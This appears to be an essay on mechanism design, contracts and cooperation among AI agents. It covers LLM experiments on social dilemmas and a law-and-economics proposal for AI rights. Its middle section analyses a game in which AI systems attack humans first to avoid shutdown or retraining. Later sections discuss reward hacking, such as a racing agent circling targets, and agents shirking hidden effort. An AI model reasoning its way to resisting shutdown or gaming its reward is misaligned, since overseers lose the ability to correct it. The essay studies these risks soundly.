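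Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line trading strategy. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to that buyer. The program had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximize anything. Yet a market of twelve copies secured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, as much as the students had. Gode and Sunder were so sure they had made a mistake that they spent months looking for bugs, but none of the many they found changed the result. Gode and Sunder (1993) concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

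The gain from a trade is the difference between what the good is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. A market loses some of the possible gain when the good goes to a buyer who values it less than another buyer does. Suppose a seller has one item, which costs nothing to supply, and two buyers value it at 100 and 60. If the seller picks a buyer at random, the average gain is 80. If each buyer bids a random amount up to their own value and the higher bid wins, the first buyer wins 70 per cent of the time and the average gain rises to 88. If the second buyer values the item at only 10, more of the gain is lost when they win, but they rarely win because they never bid above 10, and the average gain is 95.5.

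Sunder works out how much each rule contributes in the least favourable markets. If chance alone decides who gets the good, the expected gain can fall close to zero. If traders must honour their bids and better offers come first, the expected gain is at least 75 per cent of what is possible. Letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises this minimum to 81 per cent. Traders also need many chances to bid, since the figure is only 50 per cent with a single round.

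The programs' one restriction was that they could not trade at a loss. Without it, efficiency fell to about 90 per cent or lower, according to *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012). Gode and Sunder described the restriction as a budget limit that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market could impose it. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they do not have, but cannot stop a rich buyer from paying more than the good is worth to them, because the auctioneer does not know that value. The restriction is therefore an assumption that the traders know enough, and care enough about money, never to trade at a loss. Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices in the random markets did not settle, and typically varied about five times as much as prices among human traders.

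So the auction needed only a little competence from its traders, but how little depends on the details. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when traders cannot keep drawing new random prices, avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient result, and learning helps a great deal.

More competence can also make a market worse. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that simulated markets with smart traders became more efficient when the rules restricted what the traders could do. Gode and Sunder's random traders could not cheat, because the software delivered every good, collected every payment and held every trader to its bid. They also could not collude or lie about what they were selling. A cleverer selfish agent would look for chances to do all three. The efficiency figure also does not measure how traders divide the gains,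 so a market could secure 99 per cent of the possible gains and leave one side with almost nothing.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The two AI trading agents described earlier, A and B, have no software to guarantee delivery. Each gets 2 if both send what they promised and 1 if both send rubbish. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0. Four mechanisms can make honesty in each agent's interest, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

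The simplest is repetition. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. An agent that defects gains 1 at once, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is $\delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \delta/(1-\delta)$, so cooperation lasts if

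$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the chance of another round is 0.8, an agent that defects gains 1 but expects to lose 4. This deters defection only if the agents don't know in advance which round will be the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

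Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can rely on reputation instead. Each new partner sees how an agent treated others, so an agent that cheats one partner loses the cooperation of the next. The arithmetic is much the same as with repeat partners, but strangers now have to do the punishing, and they need more information to do it well. If B once refused to cooperate with a known cheat, B's record includes a defection that was really a punishment. To recognize it as one, a new partner, A, has to know the cheat's record, and possibly the records of the cheat's other partners.

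A mediator is a third party that can choose on an agent's behalf, following a plan it announces in advance. It cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects for the delegating agent if only one does. When B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. When B acts alone and A delegates, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best choice anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than acting alone, and neither agent has to remember past choices or punish defection.

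Finally, the agents can sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator $x$. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and $3-x$ by defecting. If B defects, A gets $x$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When $x$ is more than 1, cooperating is better for A whatever B does. A fine of the same size would affect the choice in the same way, but under the contract the money goes to the victim, and the agents agree to the payment themselves. Both have a reason to sign because they can each expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

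These mechanisms have different requirements. Repeated interaction requires only memory and a partner who will probably come back. Reputation requires honest records, and mediation requires a mediator that does what it announced. A contract requires a court, or a program that does a court's job, to identify who defected and penalize them, so it is of little use for things a court cannot observe, such as how hard somebody tried.

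### Language models under the four mechanisms

Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues compared all four mechanisms in *CoopEval*. They first proved that each can sustain, as an equilibrium, any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not settle what real agents will do. For example, if each agent expects the other to reject the contract, neither gains by accepting it.

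The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (working through the problem in text before answering). They told each model to maximize its own points. They also replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels so that the models would be less likely to recognize a famous game and repeat the textbook answer.

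The models played every possible match-up in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars, and each does better by slightly undercutting the other, so selfish reasoning leads both to name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money to a partner, who will multiply it and can then share the proceeds or keep them. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only half of each unit they pay in.

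With repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

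| | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Reputation (also the records of earlier partners) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

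Without a mechanism, the models defected almost every time, except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts and mediation did best overall, although the gap between mediation and repetition is smaller than repetition's margin of error.

Repeating the game worked well with two agents but secured only a third of the possible gain in the three-player public goods game. This is roughly what one would expect, because a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also punishes the third player, who did contribute. Contracts can penalize only the free-rider, and they worked even better in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

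Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. The extra information about earlier partners, which in theory helps distinguish cheats from those punishing them, seems to have done more harm than good. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, which is close to the opposite of how reputation should work. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models understand contracts and mediators more easily. A contract states the new payoffs and a mediator leaves one simple choice, whereas a model has to interpret a record of other agents' behaviour. He also suggests that reputation may have worked less well because the models had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct.

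The models probably were not doing the calculation about future rounds at all. Extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9. Cooperation under repetition barely changed, and cooperation under reputation tended to rise when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The tests do not show whether the models would stop cooperating when the theory says they should, because that happens only when the chance of another round is below one half.

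The mechanisms also required some competence, just as Kant required his devils to be intelligent. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator when that was plainly the best choice, and sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its average score under mediation was 0.24, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning.

Contracts did not always divide the gains fairly. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. Under contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 while Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have received if everyone had defected. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A contract can secure nearly all the possible gain for the group and still leave a generous member worse off than with no contract.

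The simulation of selection is perhaps the most encouraging result for the claim that rules can work without good motives. It began with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out because other models exploited its cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably took over, and the population achieved nearly all the possible gain. The models themselves did not change, so the simulation shows what happens when users keep choosing the models that earn most, not when developers train a model harder. The method could not be applied to reputation, the weakest mechanism, so there is no evidence that selection would make it effective.

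Tewolde stresses that the ranking applies to particular versions of each mechanism, and that better designs might change it. He also warns that a mechanism that helps agents cooperate can help them collude against everyone else.

### Why better reasoning can reduce cooperation

Two studies from 2025 seem to provide evidence against this. As Tewolde reports, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, and David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games. If this is a general trend, more capable models would make worse partners.

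A model that reasons better is more likely to find the choice with the highest payoff for itself, and the rules determine which choice that is. In a single prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to defect, so better reasoning leads a model that had cooperated by mistake to defect instead. Under a contract with $x$ above 1, cooperating has the highest payoff, and the same improvement in reasoning makes cooperation more reliable. In *CoopEval*, models most often explained their choices under the mechanisms by citing their own payoff and what the other players would rationally do.

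This explanation is less convincing for the repeated public goods games. Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium there too, so a good reasoner need not defect. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, and punishing one free-rider hurts the whole group, so a selfish agent that expects others to free-ride may reasonably do the same. *CoopEval* found the same weakness in its repeated public goods game.

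Reasoning may also matter less than the 2025 studies suggest. The two versions of Gemini, the cleanest comparison in *CoopEval*, scored about the same in most conditions, and both defected when there was no mechanism. *CoopEval* speculates that developers now train all new models partly on text produced by reasoning models, so a model can pick up the habit of calculating without reasoning at length itself.

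As models improve, their cooperation is more likely to last if it benefits the model than if it comes only from generosity or confusion. This gives designers a reason to get the rules right before models get much better. Gaps in the rules will also do more harm as models improve, because a better reasoner will find more of them.

### Rights that give AI systems something to lose

Contracts between people usually depend on law. An AI system today cannot own anything or sue anyone, so it cannot make an enforceable contract in its own name. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think this is dangerous for humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. Their argument is meant to keep humans safe and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or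 deserve rights.

They consider AI systems that have roughly human ability, can plan, and have goals at least partly different from humans' goals. The law treats such a system as its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, and so has a reason to shut the AI down or retrain it. If the AI resisted, the state would help the owner. Shutdown or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to attack first, targeting others as well as its owner.

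Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each player can attack the other, which means trying to permanently disempower or destroy it, or ignore the other, which means leaving it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting AI systems down or retraining them. Each cell gives the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
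| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the trading game, so both sides attack and end up with 1000 each when they could have had 3000. The numbers are only illustrative, but they rest on the assumptions that the winner of a one-sided attack gains a lot, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war between two prepared sides destroys more than a surprise attack.

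Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment, the obvious legal response, would not deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down, because it has nothing further to lose. Fining an agent with no money fails for the same reason.

Another response is to promise AI systems some basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted, while still making them work for humans. Suppose that humans give an amount $T$ to AIs that obey, so that obedient AIs get $T$ instead of 0 and humans get $5000-T$. The AIs obey if $T$ is more than 1000, which is what they would get by fighting. Humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, which would give humans 3000, if $T$ is less than 2000. Salib and Goldstein set $T$ at 1500, which leaves humans with 3500, and nobody attacks.

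This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3999 instead of 5000, $T$ would have to be both more than 1000 and less than 999, so no level of protection works. Even when some level does work, every improvement for the AIs makes the humans worse off, so the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will keep their promise. And if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would do better by attacking, because they would get 5000 instead of 3000.

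Trade is different because both sides can gain from it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a single sale. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so without a court both would cheat. A court can change these incentives, as the side payment did for the two trading agents, by making the cheat pay damages. If only one performs, each side then gets 2 after legal costs. Each therefore does better by performing, whether the other performs (3 against 2) or not (2 against 1).

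Humans and AIs can make peace more valuable by signing a very large number of small contracts, because an attack would end all future trade. For example, an AI might discover a drug in return for computing power that it can use for its own purposes. A court can enforce each of these contracts, but it could not enforce a contract not to attack, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

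The amount of trade needed to keep the peace depends on how likely the relationship is to last. Suppose that peace brings each side future gains worth $G$ on top of its 3000. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace would get $3000+G$ by doing the same and 5000 by attacking, so it keeps the peace if $G$ is more than 2000. If trade brings each side $g$ a year, and the relationship has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, the expected gains from later years are $19g$, so about 105 a year is enough. If the chance is only 80 per cent, each side needs more than 500 a year.

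With enough trade, peace becomes an equilibrium, but war remains one too. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1000 rather than 0 and trade ends either way. Law might help by leading both sides to expect peace.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems powerful enough to reliably defeat humanity may come to need nothing from humans, and they do not claim that their proposal would restrain such systems. For weaker systems, they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either do research worth 1000 dollars or inspect ten machines, while a human can inspect one machine and do no useful research. The AI gives up 100 dollars' worth of research for each inspection it does itself, so it would do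 better to pay a human 50 dollars per inspection and spend its own time on research.

The example works only if the AI's time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for 20 dollars an hour, an inspection costs only 2 dollars, and nobody will pay a human more than that to do one. Salib and Goldstein think that trade could remain worthwhile for much longer than most people expect, partly because AI labour may be so valuable elsewhere. Whether it does will depend on how fast the supply of computing power grows compared with demand.

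A more serious problem is that comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking. Humans use land, energy and computing power that an AI could use for its own purposes. If those resources are worth more to the AI than everything it could buy from humans, it does better to take them whenever it can do so with little loss to itself. In the model, this means the reward for an attack has grown faster than $G$.

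If both sides can foresee a date after which the AI will gain nothing from trade, they are like players who know which round is the last. Humans might then attack early, while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein describe this danger of a declining power striking at a rising one, and count it as a weakness of basic protections. They argue that trade avoids it because both sides gain. That seems right only while both sides expect the gains to continue. They also suggest that trade may explain why economically interdependent countries are less likely to fight. But they give the First World War as a possible example of a war begun to stop a rising power, and Britain and Germany traded heavily before it.

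Even a lasting peace might be a bad one for most people. Trade leaves both sides better off than they would be without it, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on what they earn. A human who can do one inspection an hour, at 2 dollars each, may gain from every trade and still be unable to afford food. People could live on land or shares, but many own neither. Contract rights alone do not solve this, so a government would have to tax AI systems or their owners and distribute the money. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is at least compatible with that, because an AI that holds property can pay taxes.

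A critic might also say that the proposal strengthens the systems it is supposed to restrain. An AI that can earn and own property can buy computing power, hire people and pay for influence, all of which would help it in an attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that where these rights would make any difference, we should expect them to make conflict less likely. They add that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law can punish it for fraud or violence as it punishes a company.

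Owning property gives an AI more to lose in a conflict, but it can also give it more to fight with. A million dollars in a bank that humans control adds little to an AI's ability to fight, whereas an AI that owns data centres and robot factories might be able to defend them. If that is right, what AI systems may own matters as much as whether they may own anything. A government could allow them bank accounts and ordinary purchases while limiting their control of weapons, power stations or chip factories, but it would have to enforce those limits against agents that could spend money on evading them.

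Companies already have the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems, and they also pursue goals that differ from the public's. But companies are run by people, whom a court can send to prison. A company also cannot copy itself a million times overnight. The analogy shows that the law can give such rights to something other than a human being, but it does not show that giving them to AI systems would be as safe.

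The model also treats all AI systems as one player and all humans as another, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. This makes peace easier to sustain in the model, because a single AI that breaks it loses all its future trade. If there are many AI systems, one may profit from an attack while the others lose the trade, and humans who cannot tell them apart may retaliate against all of them. In *CoopEval*, cooperation was weakest when agents faced changing partners and had only records to go on. Contracts did not have that weakness, but the experiment's software enforced every contract. Outside the experiment, a court would have to be able to find the AI that broke the contract and make it pay.

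## Duties that no contract can specify

The contracts that did so well in *CoopEval* governed games in which software recorded every move. Nearly all real agreements are incomplete, because no court can fully observe the work they cover and nobody foresees every circumstance that may arise. An agent that does only what its contract can enforce will therefore neglect some of its duties.

### Why contracts have gaps

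In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law professor Gillian Hadfield point out that a contract can leave gaps even when it looks complete. A farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People may leave such gaps because they don't foresee a problem or think it too unlikely to be worth a lawyer's time. Sometimes both sides would know what happened but neither could prove it to a court. They may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide once more is known.

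One remedy is to agree in advance who decides when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. The economist Oliver Hart and his colleagues developed this idea into a theory of ownership, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), its explanation of the two men's Nobel prize in economics that year. An owner can do anything with an asset that no contract, custom or law forbids. A researcher who owns her inventions can refuse to sell them cheaply, so she has a stronger reason to invent something valuable than she would on a fixed salary. But she also has less reason to tailor an invention to the company that wants it, because her bargaining power comes from its other possible buyers. Ownership leads people to look after whatever raises the value of what they own, which may not include everything that matters to others.

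### Paying for the measurable part

A contract can also do harm by enforcing one part of a job too well. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) examined a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents said that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which standardized tests do not measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

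Suppose a school pays a salary plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured achievement. Let $B_1$ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ the value of a little more effort on everything else. Let $s$ be the amount of other effort that a teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If the test is exact, or the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus is

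$$\alpha = B_1 - sB_2.$$

If $B_1$ is 6, $B_2$ is 8 and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is 6 − 4 = 2, a third of what the measured effort is worth. If the extra hour displaces a full hour, the formula gives −2, so the school would want to pay teachers less for higher scores. Teachers could then earn more simply by getting their students to do badly, so the best the school can do is to pay no bonus. (If one kind of teaching makes the other easier, $s$ is negative and the bonus should be larger.)

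Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about home repairs is starker. Homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. In their model, a builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without extra pay, and finds every kind of work equally tiring. Any bonus for speed then draws all his attention away from courtesy and care. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

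But a fixed wage gives the builder no reason to be careful either. It leaves him indifferent to how he spends his hours, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. That assumption holds for a value-neutral agent but fails for a self-interested one that finds careful work even slightly more tiresome than careless work. So for duties that nobody can measure, the economists advise weakening the incentives and relying on an agent that will perform those duties without them.

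The field evidence supports the first half of that advice. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, piece rates in Chinese factories raised output but lowered quality, and teachers paid by test scores spent more time preparing students for tests but showed little sign of teaching more or better in other ways. Strong incentives can work very well when one measure captures most of the job. When an American car-glass company switched to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the increase came from existing workers producing more, and the rest came from more productive people joining.

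### Reward functions have the same gaps

Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is like an incomplete contract and has gaps for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of every situation, careful specification takes time, and nobody knows how to score some of the things people care about. Their example is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning program for points. The program learned to score highly by circling a few targets, and it never finished the race.

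Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that workers arrive with interests of their own, whereas the designer chooses what an AI system pursues, but they think this difference matters less than it seems. A system trained on a reward that differs from what people want does well by its own measure at their expense, much as a self-interested worker would.

The result about teachers applies here too. Someone who asks for coffee also wants no one in the break room to get hurt. For a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward but letting other drivers merge is hard to reward, so designers may do best to reward speed less than they could. They may even do best to leave an outcome out of the reward entirely, even if they can measure it perfectly.

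This analogy is limited because the builder on a fixed wage already knows how to be courteous, and will be if nobody pays him to hurry. A program that learns only from rewards has no such habits, so it may be discourteous if its designers leave courtesy out of the reward. Language models are a partial exception because they learn a good deal about ordinary conduct from human writing before being trained with rewards.

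Ownership is even harder to apply to AI. An economist might solve a hard contracting problem by selling the firm to the agent, who would then bear all the gains and losses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for a robot is to give it the true human utility function, a complete account of what people want. That would work, but it would require solving the alignment problem, so it is not a substitute for aligned values.

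They put more hope in the way people fill gaps in contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her path. She walks around it, though the contract never mentioned vases. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might fire her, and she might feel ashamed. Law and custom have added an implied term to her contract, whereas a robot rewarded only for each box it carries would knock the vase over.

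Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could list all the implied terms for the robot. If the boxes held urgent medical equipment, nobody would care about the vase, unless perhaps the patients held it sacred. The robot would have to work out what the surrounding community expects. Barak similarly proposes that AI systems read unclear rules as ordinary jurors would. Current language models can often predict what people would say about the vase. But the human worker has a reason to act on what she knows, because breaking the vase would have bad consequences for her. An AI agent that knows the implied term and loses nothing by ignoring it needs some other reason to comply.

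### A contract that cannot depend on effort

Hidden effort is a simple case of a duty that a contract cannot enforce. For AI agents, effort could mean computing power. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) forecasts that the contract theory of AI will treat an agent's choice of which model and how much computing power to use as the hidden action.

Suppose two companies' AI agents, A and B, write a program together. Their contract can require each agent to deliver its half, but nobody can prove how thoroughly either agent tested its code. Both deliver, and their payoffs, listed with A's first, depend on each agent's effort.

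| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A makes low effort** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Low effort gives A 5 instead of 4 if B works hard, and 2 instead of 1 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both choose low effort and the total is 4, half of the possible 8. The contract can attach a bonus or fine of any size to delivery, but A delivers at either effort level. If the contract pays A an amount $x$ and B works hard, A compares $5+x$ with $4+x$ and still chooses low effort.

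Now suppose each agent is prosocial, meaning that it gives weight to others' welfare as well as its own payoff. Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s own payoff and $W$ for the total, and suppose the agent maximizes

$$V_i = u_i + \lambda W.$$

If B works hard, A gets $4+8\lambda$ from high effort and $5+6\lambda$ from low effort. If B does not, A gets $1+6\lambda$ from high effort and $2+4\lambda$ from low effort. High effort is better in both cases when $2\lambda > 1$, so it is A's dominant strategy once $\lambda$ exceeds one half.

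That standard requires only a small amount of goodwill, which is enough to produce the hard work that no payment for delivery could. Low effort raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, so an agent will work hard if it cares about its partner's payoff more than a third as much as its own. $W$ includes the agent's own payoff, so when $\lambda$ is one half, the agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1.5 and its partner's a weight of 0.5.

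### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this example with the proof mentioned earlier, that no mechanism fully closes the gap under an incomplete contract. The proof starts with a list of possible states of the world, $\omega$, each with some probability. In each state, every combination of actions $a$ produces a total welfare $W(a,\omega)$, and $W^*(\omega)$ is the highest total possible. A contract sorts the states into groups, called cells, and must apply the same rule throughout a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states.

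Write $M$ for a mechanism and $NE(M,\omega)$ for the equilibria that self-interested agents can reach under it. The cooperation gap is the average amount by which the best of these equilibria falls short of the highest possible welfare:

$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\Big[W^*(\omega) - \max_{a \in NE(M,\omega)} W(a,\omega)\Big].$$

The theorem is that $\Delta(M)$ is positive for every "strictly incontractible" mechanism. A mechanism is strictly incontractible if, in states that occur with positive probability, none of the best combinations of actions is an equilibrium.

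The proof is valid but very short. In states where no best combination is an equilibrium, every equilibrium falls short of the best outcome. In all other states the shortfall is at least zero, so the average shortfall is positive. The property already implies that self-interested choices fall short in some states, and the theorem adds only that this lowers the average. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that real mechanisms have the property.

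A gap in a contract does harm only when somebody gains by exploiting it. Suppose two delivery agents should both take the north road on some days and the south road on others, depending on which is open, but their contract cannot depend on this. If both agents can see the roads and earn more by taking the open one, they will choose correctly even if the contract doesn't mention roads.

Huang and colleagues prove that two common limits on contracts produce the property in social dilemmas where defection is always tempting. The first is missing evidence. If an agent can defect without changing anything a court can verify, the mechanism must pay it the same amount whether or not it defects, so it keeps the gain from defecting. This is why $x$ cancelled out in the example. The second is limited incentives. If an agent can gain 10 by defecting and the largest possible difference between its reward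 and its penalty is 8, it will defect even if everyone can see it. An AI agent with few assets, like the hospital's buyer with 500 dollars, is in this position.

They also claim a uniform bound, meaning a single positive loss that every such mechanism suffers at least. Let $p_{\min}$ be the probability of the least likely state, and $\gamma$ the smallest amount of welfare that any wrong combination of actions loses in any state. Then

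$$\Delta(M) \geq p_{\min}\,\gamma.$$

This follows from the paper's assumptions. Each mechanism fails in at least one state, that state has probability at least $p_{\min}$, and the resulting loss is at least $\gamma$. But the argument holds only for a finite number of states and actions, and for equilibria in which agents do not randomize. Agents that randomize could choose the best combination nearly all the time, so their average loss could be smaller than $\gamma$. The bound can also be tiny. In the programming example, there is one state and the smallest loss is 8 − 6 = 2, so the bound is 2, while the actual gap is 4. If effort mattered on only one project in a hundred, the bound would be 0.02.

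Huang and colleagues show that prosocial agents close the gap, but they assume that the agents can identify the best outcome even though the contract cannot depend on it. Goodwill would not help a glove buyer that did not know the gloves were tearing. The best outcome also becomes just one of the possible equilibria, so agents that want the same thing may still need to coordinate.

### Ways around the theorem

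Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover complete contracts, or unlimited payments tied to the right outcome. Results are much more favourable when payments can depend on what agents do. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) proves that, under some regularity conditions, payments can steer a learning agent so that the average welfare loss shrinks towards zero. Huang and colleagues wrote in their May 2026 abstract that no "realistic" mechanism could eliminate the loss. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* uses "common" instead, which is safer because several mechanisms outside the theorem are realistic enough to consider.

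In the programming example, suppose a court can measure the total value of the program but not either agent's effort. If the total is 6, the court knows that one agent shirked, but not which one. Payments between A and B cannot fix this. Whatever one pays, the other receives, so at least one of them would still gain by shirking. Holmström's solution, as described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, is to bring in an outsider, or "budget breaker", who takes money from the whole team when it does badly. Suppose each agent pays the outsider 2 if the total is 6, and 5 if it is 4. If B works hard, A now gets 4 from high effort and 3 from low effort. If B shirks, A gets −1 from high effort and −3 from low effort. High effort is therefore dominant for both agents, even if neither cares about the other.

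However, the outsider earns 4 when one agent shirks, so it could secretly pay B 1.5 to shirk and still keep 2.5. The agents also need enough money to pay the penalties, and an honest agent pays as much as the shirker. Still, the example shows that hidden effort makes a contract fail only if the results are hidden too.

The agents could also be asked what they know. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) explains that mechanism design ordinarily lets agents report private information, and that in some mechanisms honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. The second-price auction for a painting was one such mechanism. The formal definition in Huang and colleagues' paper has no separate step for these reports, but they discuss an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that parties who can predict their payoffs, and can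 commit not to renegotiate, may do as well as if the contract described every state. Other economists have replied that these conditions demand too much foresight and commitment.

Asking agents to report their private information does not solve every problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no mechanism can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money or forcing somebody to take part. An agent can also report honestly and then shirk. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that AI agents may still choose their actions privately after reporting, but that a designer can control their access to tools, computing power and other systems. A designer who cannot verify effort may still be able to limit the damage from low effort.

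Repeated dealings also help, because a partner can act on what it could not prove in court. If A works hard and receives 1 instead of 4, it knows that B shirked. If A then makes low effort forever, B gains 1 by shirking and loses 2 in every later round. B therefore does better to work hard if the chance of another round is at least one third, by the same arithmetic as for the two trading agents. Cooperation is harder to sustain when bad luck can also produce a low payoff, because A might then punish a partner that had worked hard.

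### Language models with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested their ideas on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemma-4-31B in 27,000 single-round games. In a typical scenario, two companies that rent out AI models each decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Half the games were prisoner's dilemmas, and the other half were stag hunts, in which cooperating is best if the partner cooperates but risky if it doesn't.

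Each game had a simple version, with a choice between cooperating and defecting, and a version in which each agent also chose high or low effort. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own payoff, told others to maximize the group's total, and gave the rest neither instruction. Agents played without a contract, with a written contract that nobody enforced, or with an enforced one. They negotiated each contract for up to five turns. To enforce a contract, another model turned it into a program that could fine an agent, transfer points or overrule an agent's choice. The program never received the effort levels, and the agents could not mention effort in the contract.

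The table gives the percentage of prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort that ended in the best outcome, in which both agents cooperated and put in high effort.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximize group total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

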